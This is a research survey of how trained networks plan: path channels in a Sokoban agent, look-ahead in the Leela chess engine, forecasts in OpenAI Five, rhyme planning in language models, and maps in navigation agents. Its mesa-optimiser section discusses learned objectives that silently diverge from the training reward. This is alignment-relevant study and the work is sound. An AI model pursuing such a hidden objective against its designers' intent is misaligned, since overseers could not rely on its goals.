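A route begins as two separate pieces, one at the box and one at the target, both computed from the picture of the board. The encoder's two convolutions have no non-linear step between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply them with the weights that feed a path channel to get a single filter, nine squares wide, from the picture to the channel. For a typical "box right" channel, the filter activates a few squares to the right of a box and a few to the left of a target, because a box whose last push goes right must reach the target from the left. The agent's position starts path segments in the same way.

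*Plan extension kernels* lengthen both pieces. They are convolution weights between path channels, arranged so that activity on one square produces activity on a neighbouring one. In the "right" channel, a forward kernel copies activity one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, where the box would have been before. Turn kernels connect different channels: a box pushed down arrives on the square below, and from there it could go right. Leaving out the gates, the duplicate channels and most of the possible turns, the update for the "right" activity at column $x$ and row $y$ (counted from the top) is roughly

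$$p_\rightarrow(x,y) \;\leftarrow\; w_s\,p_\rightarrow(x,y) + w_f\,p_\rightarrow(x-1,y) + w_b\,p_\rightarrow(x+1,y) + w_t\,p_\downarrow(x,y-1) - w_c\,p_\downarrow(x,y) + e_\rightarrow(x,y)$$

The terms with $w_f$, $w_b$ and $w_t$ are the forward, backward and turn kernels. The term $e_\rightarrow$ combines the signals from the encoder and the channels that mark objects. It is positive beside boxes and targets and negative on walls. The weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ control the choice between directions. Since $w_f$ and $w_b$ are larger than $w_t$, a route runs straight until something stops it.

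The real weights are messier. The pattern is clear in the average over many kernels. Many individual kernels also show it, but usually shifted or spread over an extra square or two.

A kernel moves activity by only one square, but each direction has copies in different layers, so a route can grow by several squares per move. On a 20-by-20 level, the pieces of the route reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps.

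This account also explains why the DRC fails on long zig-zag corridors however many thinking steps it takes. Activity weakens as it travels, and the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares. If this is the cause, stronger weights should help. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by a constant, without retraining, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 squares. Before the change, it had failed on those of 16 by 16 and above. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it had managed at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

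According to the paper's main text, the network solves the 40-by-40 level when its weights are scaled by 1.4. The appendix instead gives a factor of 1.2, and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere becomes chaotic. The appendix is more detailed, so its figure is probably right. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the hidden-state weights, so the extension kernels may not fully explain the improvement.

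### Retreating from dead ends

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a route through walls and past its target. Negative signals from the encoder and the target channels prevent this by cancelling activity that spreads onto walls or beyond the target.

The same signals can remove a path that has already formed, because the kernels carry negative activity along it as well as positive. The backward kernels carry a negative value from the end of the path to its beginning, and the forward kernels carry one from the beginning to the end.

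Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20-by-20 level. The piece of the plan growing backward from the target reaches a fork, where the box could arrive from above or from the left. The weights that extend a path in a straight line are stronger, so the piece grows upward through the "down" channel. It meets a wall, turns a corner into the "right" channel and meets a second wall. At that square, the "right" activity becomes strongly negative, and the negative value spreads back along the path. This weakens the "down" activity at the fork until it can no longer suppress the path from the left, which grows instead and joins the piece growing from the box.

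When the researchers forced the activity near the second wall to be positive, the retreat never happened and the finished plan ran through the wall. They then repeated the test on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a square of the plan lost more than half its activity in one step, just after a neighbouring square had gone negative, and forced the neighbour's activity to be positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest that negative activity in the short-term channels also helps to choose between routes and to avoid locking the level. If they are right, pruning accounts for only about half of the short-term cases.

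### Choosing between two equal routes

On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other through the $w_c$ term in the update, and each direction reinforces itself through $w_s$. The strongest direction therefore grows and suppresses the others until only it remains, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *winner-takes-all*. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so a square can keep a push planned for later while its short-term channels settle on another direction.

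They demonstrated it with a box that can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Reduced to sixteen squares, with the box on the top-left square and the target at T, the plan develops like this:

```
second tick        sixth tick         later

↓→  →   .   .      ↓   →   →   ↓      ↓   .   .   .
↓   .   .   .      ↓   .   .   ↓      ↓   .   .   .
.   .   .   ↓      ↓   .   .   ↓      ↓   .   .   .
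.   .   →   T      →   →   →   T      →   →   →   T
```

By the second tick, the encoder has started both routes at both ends. At the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.

From the third tick to the fifth, the straight kernels lengthen all four pieces. The corners get support from two sides. At the bottom left, for instance, a turn kernel continues the piece that runs down from the box, while a backward kernel continues the piece that runs rightward into the target.

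At the sixth tick, the last of the second step, "down" wins on the box's square. Extension continues until the eighth tick, and the losing route dies away as its suppressed first square stops supporting the rest. (The real level is larger, and the DRC would need fewer ticks to fill a board this small.)

A simplified calculation shows why a small lead is enough. After training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and from one direction to another about −0.2. If the box's square received no other input, each tick would turn the activities $d$ for "down" and $r$ for "right" into $0.5d - 0.2r$ and $0.5r - 0.2d$. This multiplies their sum by 0.3 and their difference by 0.7, so the difference grows relative to the sum by a factor of about 2.3 per tick. If the activities started at 0.52 and 0.48, the weaker one would fall below zero on the fourth tick. An exact tie would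 also break, because "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right" does.

When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as the explanation predicts. However, the agent does not always stick with its first choice. In a similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues built in 2024, where the agent itself had two equally good paths, it walked three steps right, came back and went left.

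The winner-takes-all pattern appears early in training. For the first 10 million steps, the weights between directions were close to zero and, if anything, had the opposite pattern. Winner-takes-all was in place by 19 million steps, under 1% of the full run, and the weights only grew after that. The benefit from thinking time also emerged early, which is consistent with winner-takes-all contributing to it, but many other parts of the network were changing too.

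The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic labeling method found an average of about 27 box channels and 7 agent channels per network, though its labels matched the hand labels on the original network only moderately (an F1 of 73.7% for the box and agent channels). All four networks had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had clear inhibition between directions. Training a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban seems to lead to this solution regularly. It is unknown whether a transformer or a ResNet would learn it.

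### From the plan to a move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. One set of kernels therefore copies the "box down" activity into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to the box.

Four more channels, one per direction, then pick out the agent's next move. They subtract box activity from agent activity and combine the result with a signal that marks where the agent is standing, so only the entry on that square remains strong. Pool-and-inject copies this entry to the whole board, where the output layer reads it. After the move, the new image of the board produces activity of the opposite sign on the squares where the agent and any box have arrived, which deletes the executed step from the plan.

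Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain all of the agent's behavior. It sometimes pushes one box a few times, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but they do not know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Which rules of the game the weights contain

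The extension kernels encode where a push takes a box, since each links a square to the next square in its direction. The negative signals at walls encode some of the cases in which a push is impossible. The shift from box channels to agent channels encodes the requirement that the agent be behind the box. The network was not trained directly on these rules, and it uses them for routes it later abandons as well as for those it follows, so it represents more than its own future behaviour.

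Taufeeque and colleagues claim only to have found part of a transition model. They did not show that one can recover the whole next board from the network for an arbitrary position and push. The kernels they describe work one square at a time, but the result of a push in Sokoban often depends on where the other boxes will be by then. They mention heuristics for avoiding deadlocks but do not work out how these operate. In one level from 2024, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, so anything the network has learned about how boxes interfere with each other is incomplete or does not always affect the plan.

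### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, for 250 million steps instead of two billion. They decoded its plan at every tick and saw several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which they described as parallelized bidirectional search. Routes also formed when they removed the agent from the board, and changed when walls appeared or vanished partway through a level. They called this evidence qualitative.

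Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had not found two plans present at the same time. They had also trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of the return, to test whether the network compares plans by value. A probe that saw a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variance, but it probably did so by relying on the number of squares in the plan, since each further square adds a step penalty. Averaging the activations over the board first worked almost as well. Probes that saw one square at a time explained between 41% and 79% of the variance, and the researchers could not find the values of separate plans in their output.

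The circuit removes one of their reasons, because two routes do coexist for several ticks before a mechanism in the network keeps one and deletes the other. It is still disputed whether this mechanism evaluates anything. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the activity in the path channels to a Q-function for pushing a box in a given direction from a given square. Targets send out positive activity and obstacles send out negative activity, both spread along the routes, and the network keeps the route with the highest total.

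This value-like signal leaves out the reward's 0.1 penalty for each step, which would make a true Q-function lower for a longer route. The researchers tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the starting memory, each with its last two squares missing, and the network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left out three squares from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect first. When both routes connect at the same time, it chooses the one that arrives with stronger activity.

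The DRC's method can count as search even if it doesn't compare the predicted values of plans. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, explores outward from the start and returns the first route that reaches the goal. This is the shortest route because the algorithm tries shorter routes first, so it never has to score any. A definition of search that requires comparing predicted values would have to be stretched to include breadth-first search. The DRC's method resembles breadth-first search from both ends, but it prefers straight lines and can backtrack. Bush's group therefore seems right to call it search when it finds one box's route to a target.

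Much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in choosing which box to move first and which target to assign it, and the circuit does not explain how the DRC makes either choice. Both examples of winner-takes-all selection involve a single box. Bush's group saw their agent reassign boxes to different targets while planning, but no one has traced this to a mechanism. Learned rules of thumb could still largely determine these choices, while something like search finds the routes.

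### The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible network weights for ones that earn more reward. The objective that a mesa-optimiser uses is its *mesa-objective*.

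Behaviour alone doesn't show whether something meets the definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the optimising.

A mesa-objective can differ from the reward without anyone noticing during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal would earn full reward until it met a blue door.

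Taufeeque and colleagues had already called the DRC a mesa-optimiser in their 2024 post about pacing, before they understood its circuit. Their evidence then was mainly the network's behaviour and a plan that probes could decode. After analysing the circuit, they claim to have established that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They identify the planning process as the search and the path-channel activity as the learned value function, which differs from the reward because it ignores the cost of each step.

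The network meets one part of the definition because nobody designed its planning process. It also meets the requirement of internal search reasonably well, at least for routes. An explicitly represented objective is harder to find. The network represents the targets' locations, but these are only inputs to an objective. The rule that boxes should go to targets comes from the encoder's weights, which start routes at both, and from the kernels that join those routes. The activity that decides between routes also depends on which route connected first, how straight each one is, and the accidental fact that "down" reinforces itself more than "right". This activity could be called a value function, but it is hard to say which part of it is the objective and which part is the procedure for pursuing it.

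Hubinger's group anticipated some of this difficulty. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of their second chapter, they acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, so it would be hard to judge whether a particular network is one. Evan Hubinger repeated on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define.

A loose definition of "learned optimiser" includes very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short account of the work at FAR.AI that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that solves mazes by marking dead ends until only the path is left. It classes this network as technically a learned optimiser, because the network can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to teach much about more capable optimisers. The DRC does more, since it handles several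 boxes and plans around irreversible mistakes, but its range of goals is nearly as narrow.

An experimenter could test whether the network has an objective by editing the target channels, which supposedly represent it. If the network then planned routes to a square the experimenter had chosen, and pruned and selected among them as usual, the goal would at least be separable from the search method. Even then, the objective would be a location on the board, and it would be difficult to redirect the search toward any other kind of goal.

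In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches has a coherent objective, but noted that this might be wrong. The DRC gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because its search is much easier to identify than any goal of that search. The one known mismatch with the reward is mild. In the level with the two prepared routes, choosing the 13-square route over the 7-square one adds about six moves and lowers the reward by about 0.6, out of more than 10. The network made this error only when given an artificial starting memory.

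## Look-ahead in chess, Dota and language models, and networks where it was not found

Researchers have looked for representations of the future in networks other than the Sokoban-playing DRC, including ones that play chess and Dota 2, solve mazes and write text. But several of these networks are not model-free agents, because they learned from the results of a search, from worked solutions or from existing text. The most detailed evidence outside Sokoban comes from a chess network that learned to imitate a search.

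### Chess: a network trained on the results of search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In normal play it combines a neural network with a tree search. Its training games come from the engine playing itself. For each position, training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the share of search visits each move received. The version researchers have studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

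Leela is therefore not model-free. The search that produced its training targets used a perfect model of chess, and the targets already reflect what happens several moves later. The network's input also contains some of the rules, because the code for each square lists the squares a piece could reach from it in one move. However, the network can also play without search, choosing a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network works out future moves during that pass.

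They used puzzles with a single winning line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a smaller, weaker version of it does not. Simple rules are unlikely to be enough to solve these puzzles.

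Leela is a *transformer*, a type of network that keeps separate activations for each part of its input and moves information between the parts through components called *attention heads*. In Leela, the parts are the 64 squares of the board. If the network represents the rook's arrival on h4, the activations for h4 are a natural place to look for that representation.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations of one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the probability Leela gives the right move drops sharply, that square held information the network needed.

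In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, patching the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the important square was the one where the first move would land.

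One attention head in layer 12 helps explain this shift. An attention head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In many puzzles, this head carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting only the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together.

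Jenner and colleagues identified 78 other heads, out of the network's 360, that carry information along knight, bishop or rook moves. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move, such as what the rook would attack from h4. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that moves there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

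They also trained a probe to find the third move's square $t_3$ from the first move's square $t_1$. Apart from a constant, it computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{T}\,U^{T}V\,h_{t_1}\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the activations at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The probe scores how well each square's activations match those of the first move's square, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The random copy contains no chess knowledge, so this comparison alone would not exclude a probe that relies on general features such as which squares are under attack. The patching results are harder to explain in that way.

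Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions, but they did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one continuation often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is closer to search, because a first move becomes less likely when a later move in its line is disrupted.

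Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe recovered the seventh with only low accuracy. The results varied greatly with the type of position. For example, the layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. The head appears to respond to this pattern later in a line as well as at the start. This response could be a reusable step of a look-ahead procedure or a memorised tactical pattern that spans three moves. Cruz concludes that he cannot tell from his experiments whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

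Leela does not always play the winning line, even when it finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations after each layer to the output head to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. Using selection rules like those of Jenner's group, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 in which an intermediate layer has the right move but the final output does not. In almost half of these "forgotten" puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

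The same tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe found the third move in 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Most of the moves Leela missed were sacrifices, and it usually played quiet moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

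The researchers tested whether training had taught Leela the wrong move by running the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. The search devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training would have favoured the solution if such positions had come up. The network had probably learned a preference for cautious moves that works in most games but outweighs the look-ahead in these puzzles. The presence of a look-ahead mechanism therefore does not mean that Leela will play every short checkmate.

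### Dota 2: forecasts read from an agent's memory

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it without search or a model of its environment, using PPO on games against current and past versions of itself. A separate LSTM controls each of the five characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting abandoned games as wins, when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days in April 2019.

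The agent had a discount factor of $1 - 1/6300$ and made seven or eight decisions per second, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted for more than a third of its value. But training passed errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so it could not directly adjust what the network stored for use a minute later.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested whether the LSTMs' hidden state nevertheless contained information about events that far ahead. They trained decoders, small neural networks with several layers, to predict which buildings the team would destroy, which places on the map a character would reach, and when it would kill or die. Waiting for each game to end before labelling the data would have been slow, so they used a label that fades with distance from the event. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event occurs and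 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$, the label is 1 when the event occurs and about 0.6 a minute earlier. When a stretch of play ended before the event, the decoder's prediction at the end of the stretch replaced the unobserved outcome, much as a value function estimates future rewards.

The researchers report that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first match against OG, the reigning world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the agent's team was about to destroy them. In the second match, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower. Decoders applied to later versions of the agent could generally predict events further ahead.

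OpenAI Five is a clear case of model-free training, but the evidence that it plans is weak, and much weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban experiments. Predicting an event from the hidden state does not show that the agent has planned it, and some of the predicted events, such as the agent's own death or the loss of its buildings, are ones no agent would plan. A decoder could also infer a coming attack from the present situation, if the hidden state records that five characters are walking towards a tower. Raiman and colleagues report no baseline trained on the game observations alone, like the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, and they did not edit the hidden state to see whether the team would attack a different tower.

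### Language models: choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing text, so planning in them would not show what reward alone can produce. The relevant studies examine activations, not the reasoning that many models write out before answering. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues showed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it begins the second line of a couplet, and that suppressing "rabbit" changes what it writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this in three families of open models. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. But when the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different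 rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of attempts. The others, including a model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line, so they did not need to choose a rhyme at the line break. Results also conflict on whether a planned rhyme affects the words a model writes before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found no sign of this in poetry by Qwen-3 models, but some in their prose, while *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning for rhymes across 23 open models.

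Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text. A probe trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. These models write fluent prose without linearly encoding the specific words they will use that far ahead, although they might still represent the topic or general course of the argument.

### Mazes: a goal without a known plan, and a route without search

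Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that other researchers had trained from reward alone, using PPO on 100,000 mazes with a reward of +10 for reaching a piece of cheese. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner.

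The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They could also often draw the agent to a chosen part of the maze by changing one of 32,768 activations, though this worked less well for places far from the agent's usual path to the corner.

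Researchers can therefore find and move part of the goal in this agent, which nobody has shown as clearly for the DRC. But Mini and colleagues concentrated on the goal and did not test whether the agent also stores a route. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict whether the agent chose the cheese or the corner, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that the agent doesn't compare full routes when it chooses, since straight-line distance ignores walls and would be irrelevant to that comparison. It could still choose its goal this way and then work out a route to it.

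The mazes also give little reason to search. They have no loops, so only one route leads to each square, and a wrong turn wastes time but can be undone.

A network can produce a complete route without search. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested two networks that other groups had trained on mazes paired with correct solutions, rather than on reward. Each network takes a picture of a maze and improves its drawing of the path over many passes. DT-Net, a recurrent network trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, solved every 99-by-99 maze in the test when given 3,000 passes. This seems to be strong evidence that it had learned a general method of finding routes.

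DT-Net's method appears to be dead-end filling, which the account from FAR.AI described. This method only blocks off dead ends, so it never proposes routes to evaluate or compare. If the maze contains a loop, both ways around it remain, because neither is a dead end. DT-Net also leaves loops in its answers, and more passes did not help with them. Its output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many where both were wrong. The DRC handles a similar choice by letting one of two routes suppress the other.

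DT-Net solved a maze 11 times as wide as any in training, but it does not follow dead-end filling exactly. In its training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues made the seemingly trivial change of moving the start to places with several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling would still work there. The accuracy of the other network, PI-Net, fell to 94%.

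### Which conditions go with look-ahead

The networks differ in several ways at once:

| Network | Learned from | Recurrent | Activations laid out like the board | Irreversible moves | Evidence of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, Sokoban | reward | yes | yes | yes | probes, edits and analysis of the weights |
| ResNet, Sokoban | reward | no | yes | yes | probe |
| Leela | search results | no | yes | yes | probes, patching and blocked connections |
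| OpenAI Five | reward | yes | no | some | decoders only |
| Maze agent | reward | no | yes | no | tests of the goal, not of a route |
| DT-Net | worked solutions | yes | yes | no | full route, apparently without search |
| Gemma-3-27B | mainly text | no | no | yes, as earlier words stay | probes and patching for a rhyme |

Look-ahead does not require recurrence. Leela computes its future moves in a single pass, and a probe can read future box directions from the Sokoban ResNet about as well as from the DRC. A deep enough network can apparently use its layers in place of repeated passes. Guez and colleagues compared networks with and without recurrence on Sokoban, and Ghugare and colleagues varied the number of passes on other tasks, but both mainly measured the agents' performance. Their results show that repeated computation improves performance, but not that it makes a plan more likely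 to form.

The number of steps a network can work out in one pass seems limited. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave language models path-finding problems and let them learn only from the final answer. Small transformers discovered strategies that needed up to three internal steps, and two much larger models reached five after further training. GPT-5.4 managed seven when the prompt contained a few examples. Yet a strategy learned on problems of up to five steps could work on problems of eight. The networks could therefore carry out more steps than they could discover, so the number of layers was not the only limit. Reward-trained agents may face a similar difficulty, since their training doesn't show them the intermediate steps either.

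Most of the strong evidence of planning comes from networks whose activations are laid out like the board, but this may be partly because plans are easier to find in them. Jenner's group knew which activations to patch for h4 because Leela keeps separate ones for that square, and the Sokoban probes also read one square at a time. OpenAI Five's hidden state has no such layout, so researchers could easily miss a plan stored there. In Sokoban, the flat LSTM solved far fewer levels than the DRC, so layout does affect performance, but that comparison does not show whether the flat network forms worse plans or none at all.

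Knutson and colleagues tested the effect of varied training mazes separately from the effect of network type. They retrained DT-Net and a simpler relative of PI-Net on mazes of a fixed size, changing only how often the mazes contained loops. Even a few loops greatly raised accuracy across the test mazes. But the retrained networks became worse at extending their method to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their answers to any known algorithm. More varied training can evidently make a network more accurate without making its method more systematic. The choice of network mattered less than the training mazes. For Sokoban, Guez and colleagues had varied the number of training levels, but they measured performance on new levels, not whether the network had a plan.

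Irreversible moves are a plausible cause of look-ahead, since an agent has the most reason to plan when it cannot undo a mistake. The table fits this explanation, and so do the results from Leela, where Jenner and colleagues found stronger effects when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, usually after a sacrifice. However, the mazes also differ from Sokoban and chess in having few real choices, and none of these studies changed only whether moves can be undone. A fairly direct test would be to train the same DRC on the same Sokoban levels, but let the player pull boxes as well as push them, and check whether path channels still form.

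## Maps, memory and learned dynamics in agents trained on reward

In many environments, an agent observes only a small part of the state at a time, unlike a Sokoban player, who sees the whole board. The agent can earn more reward if it remembers what it observed earlier or predicts what it can't observe now. Researchers have found a rough map in the memory of agents that walk through buildings, and they have trained a predictor of the next observation without scoring its predictions. They have also tried to infer what an agent has learned about its environment's rules from its choices and value estimates, which are less direct evidence.

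### Blind agents that build maps

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in digital copies of real houses. Each agent receives the goal as coordinates relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. It can step forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

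These agents are blind. Apart from the goal, they receive only their own position and heading relative to the start, a signal when they are close to the goal, and their previous action. Nothing in the input describes walls, so when an agent walks into one, the only sign is that its position changes less than it should have.

The network is a three-layer LSTM whose memory is a flat list of 3,072 numbers, with no built-in layout resembling a floor plan. The researchers trained it with PPO for about two billion steps. At each step, the reward was the reduction in the remaining walking distance to the goal, minus a small time penalty, and stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Walking distance is measured around walls, so the reward depended on the layout of the house. But the agent never received the reward as an input, and it got no reward during testing.

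The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never entered. Its paths had an average efficiency of 62.9%, which Wijmans and colleagues calculated by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the agent took, counting failures as zero. For comparison, they programmed a simple algorithm that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Its efficiency was only 46%, even when they told it which way around each obstacle was better. An agent with a depth camera, trained by another group, succeeded about as often as the blind agent and had an efficiency of 83%.

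Like the algorithm, the blind agent spends most of its time near walls. This seems to be a way of coping with an unknown building. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned to take near-perfect shortest paths instead, but it failed completely in every other house.

The agent depends on its memory over long stretches. If the network could use only its latest observation, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept rising as the researchers let it use more of its past, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 metres on average. (Cutting off a network's memory puts it in a situation it never met in training, so 1,000 is a rough figure. But agents trained from the start with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than those with unlimited memory.)

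Some of the information in the agent's memory is easy to read. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues needed a much larger decoder with many layers to read the layout of the house. They trained it to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking where one can walk within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by *intersection over union*, the area it shared with the true plan divided by the area the two covered together, and the average was 32.5%.

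As a control, the researchers moved an untrained network with random weights along the same paths and trained a decoder on its memory in the same way. That decoder scored 12.5%. This control, which is close to the one Li and colleagues recommend, shows that training made the layout easier to recover, but not that everything on the decoded map came from the agent. When the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second one parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions also rely on what the decoder has learned about how houses look.

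The same test gave mixed results for sighted agents. The untrained memory scored slightly higher on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained one scored higher on accuracy averaged over walkable and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember it. If they are right, a network's ability to store a map is weak evidence that training will produce one. Varying how far the agents can see would test their explanation directly.

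### A second agent inherits the memory

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory would help another agent find its way, in an experiment modelled on Menzel's 1973 work with chimpanzees. Menzel had someone carry a chimpanzee around and show it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route.

In the artificial version, one blind agent walked from a start S to a target T. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second blind agent of the same design, trained to use such memories, and placed the second agent at S. The second agent's paths to T were 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first.

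The inherited memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points in this comparison. The second agent also had two other advantages. It attempted only the 95% of walks that the first agent had completed, and it started out facing the same way as the first agent on arrival. Second agents with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network, had the same two advantages and scored about 13 points lower than the one with the trained memory. The memory's benefit is still large, and it makes a blind agent as efficient as the best sighted ones.

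The memory was just as useful when the second agent had to walk from T back to S, where a stored sequence of actions would have been little help.

Much of the improvement comes from leaving out detours. The researchers marked the first agent's loops by hand and found at least one in 62% of 216 sampled walks. The loops were 101 steps long on average, and the second agent skipped most of them. The researchers also trained decoders to recover the first agent's earlier positions from its memory. The decoders made larger errors for positions on a loop, so the memory seems to keep the useful part of the route and lose the rest.

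If the memory contained only this tidied route and no map, the second agent should stay on the first one's path. On walks where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent was an average of 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that it cuts across floor the first agent never touched, for example by crossing a room diagonally. The distances are only one or two steps, though the averages include doorways and corridors, where the paths can hardly differ. They are modest evidence for a map that extends beyond the route.

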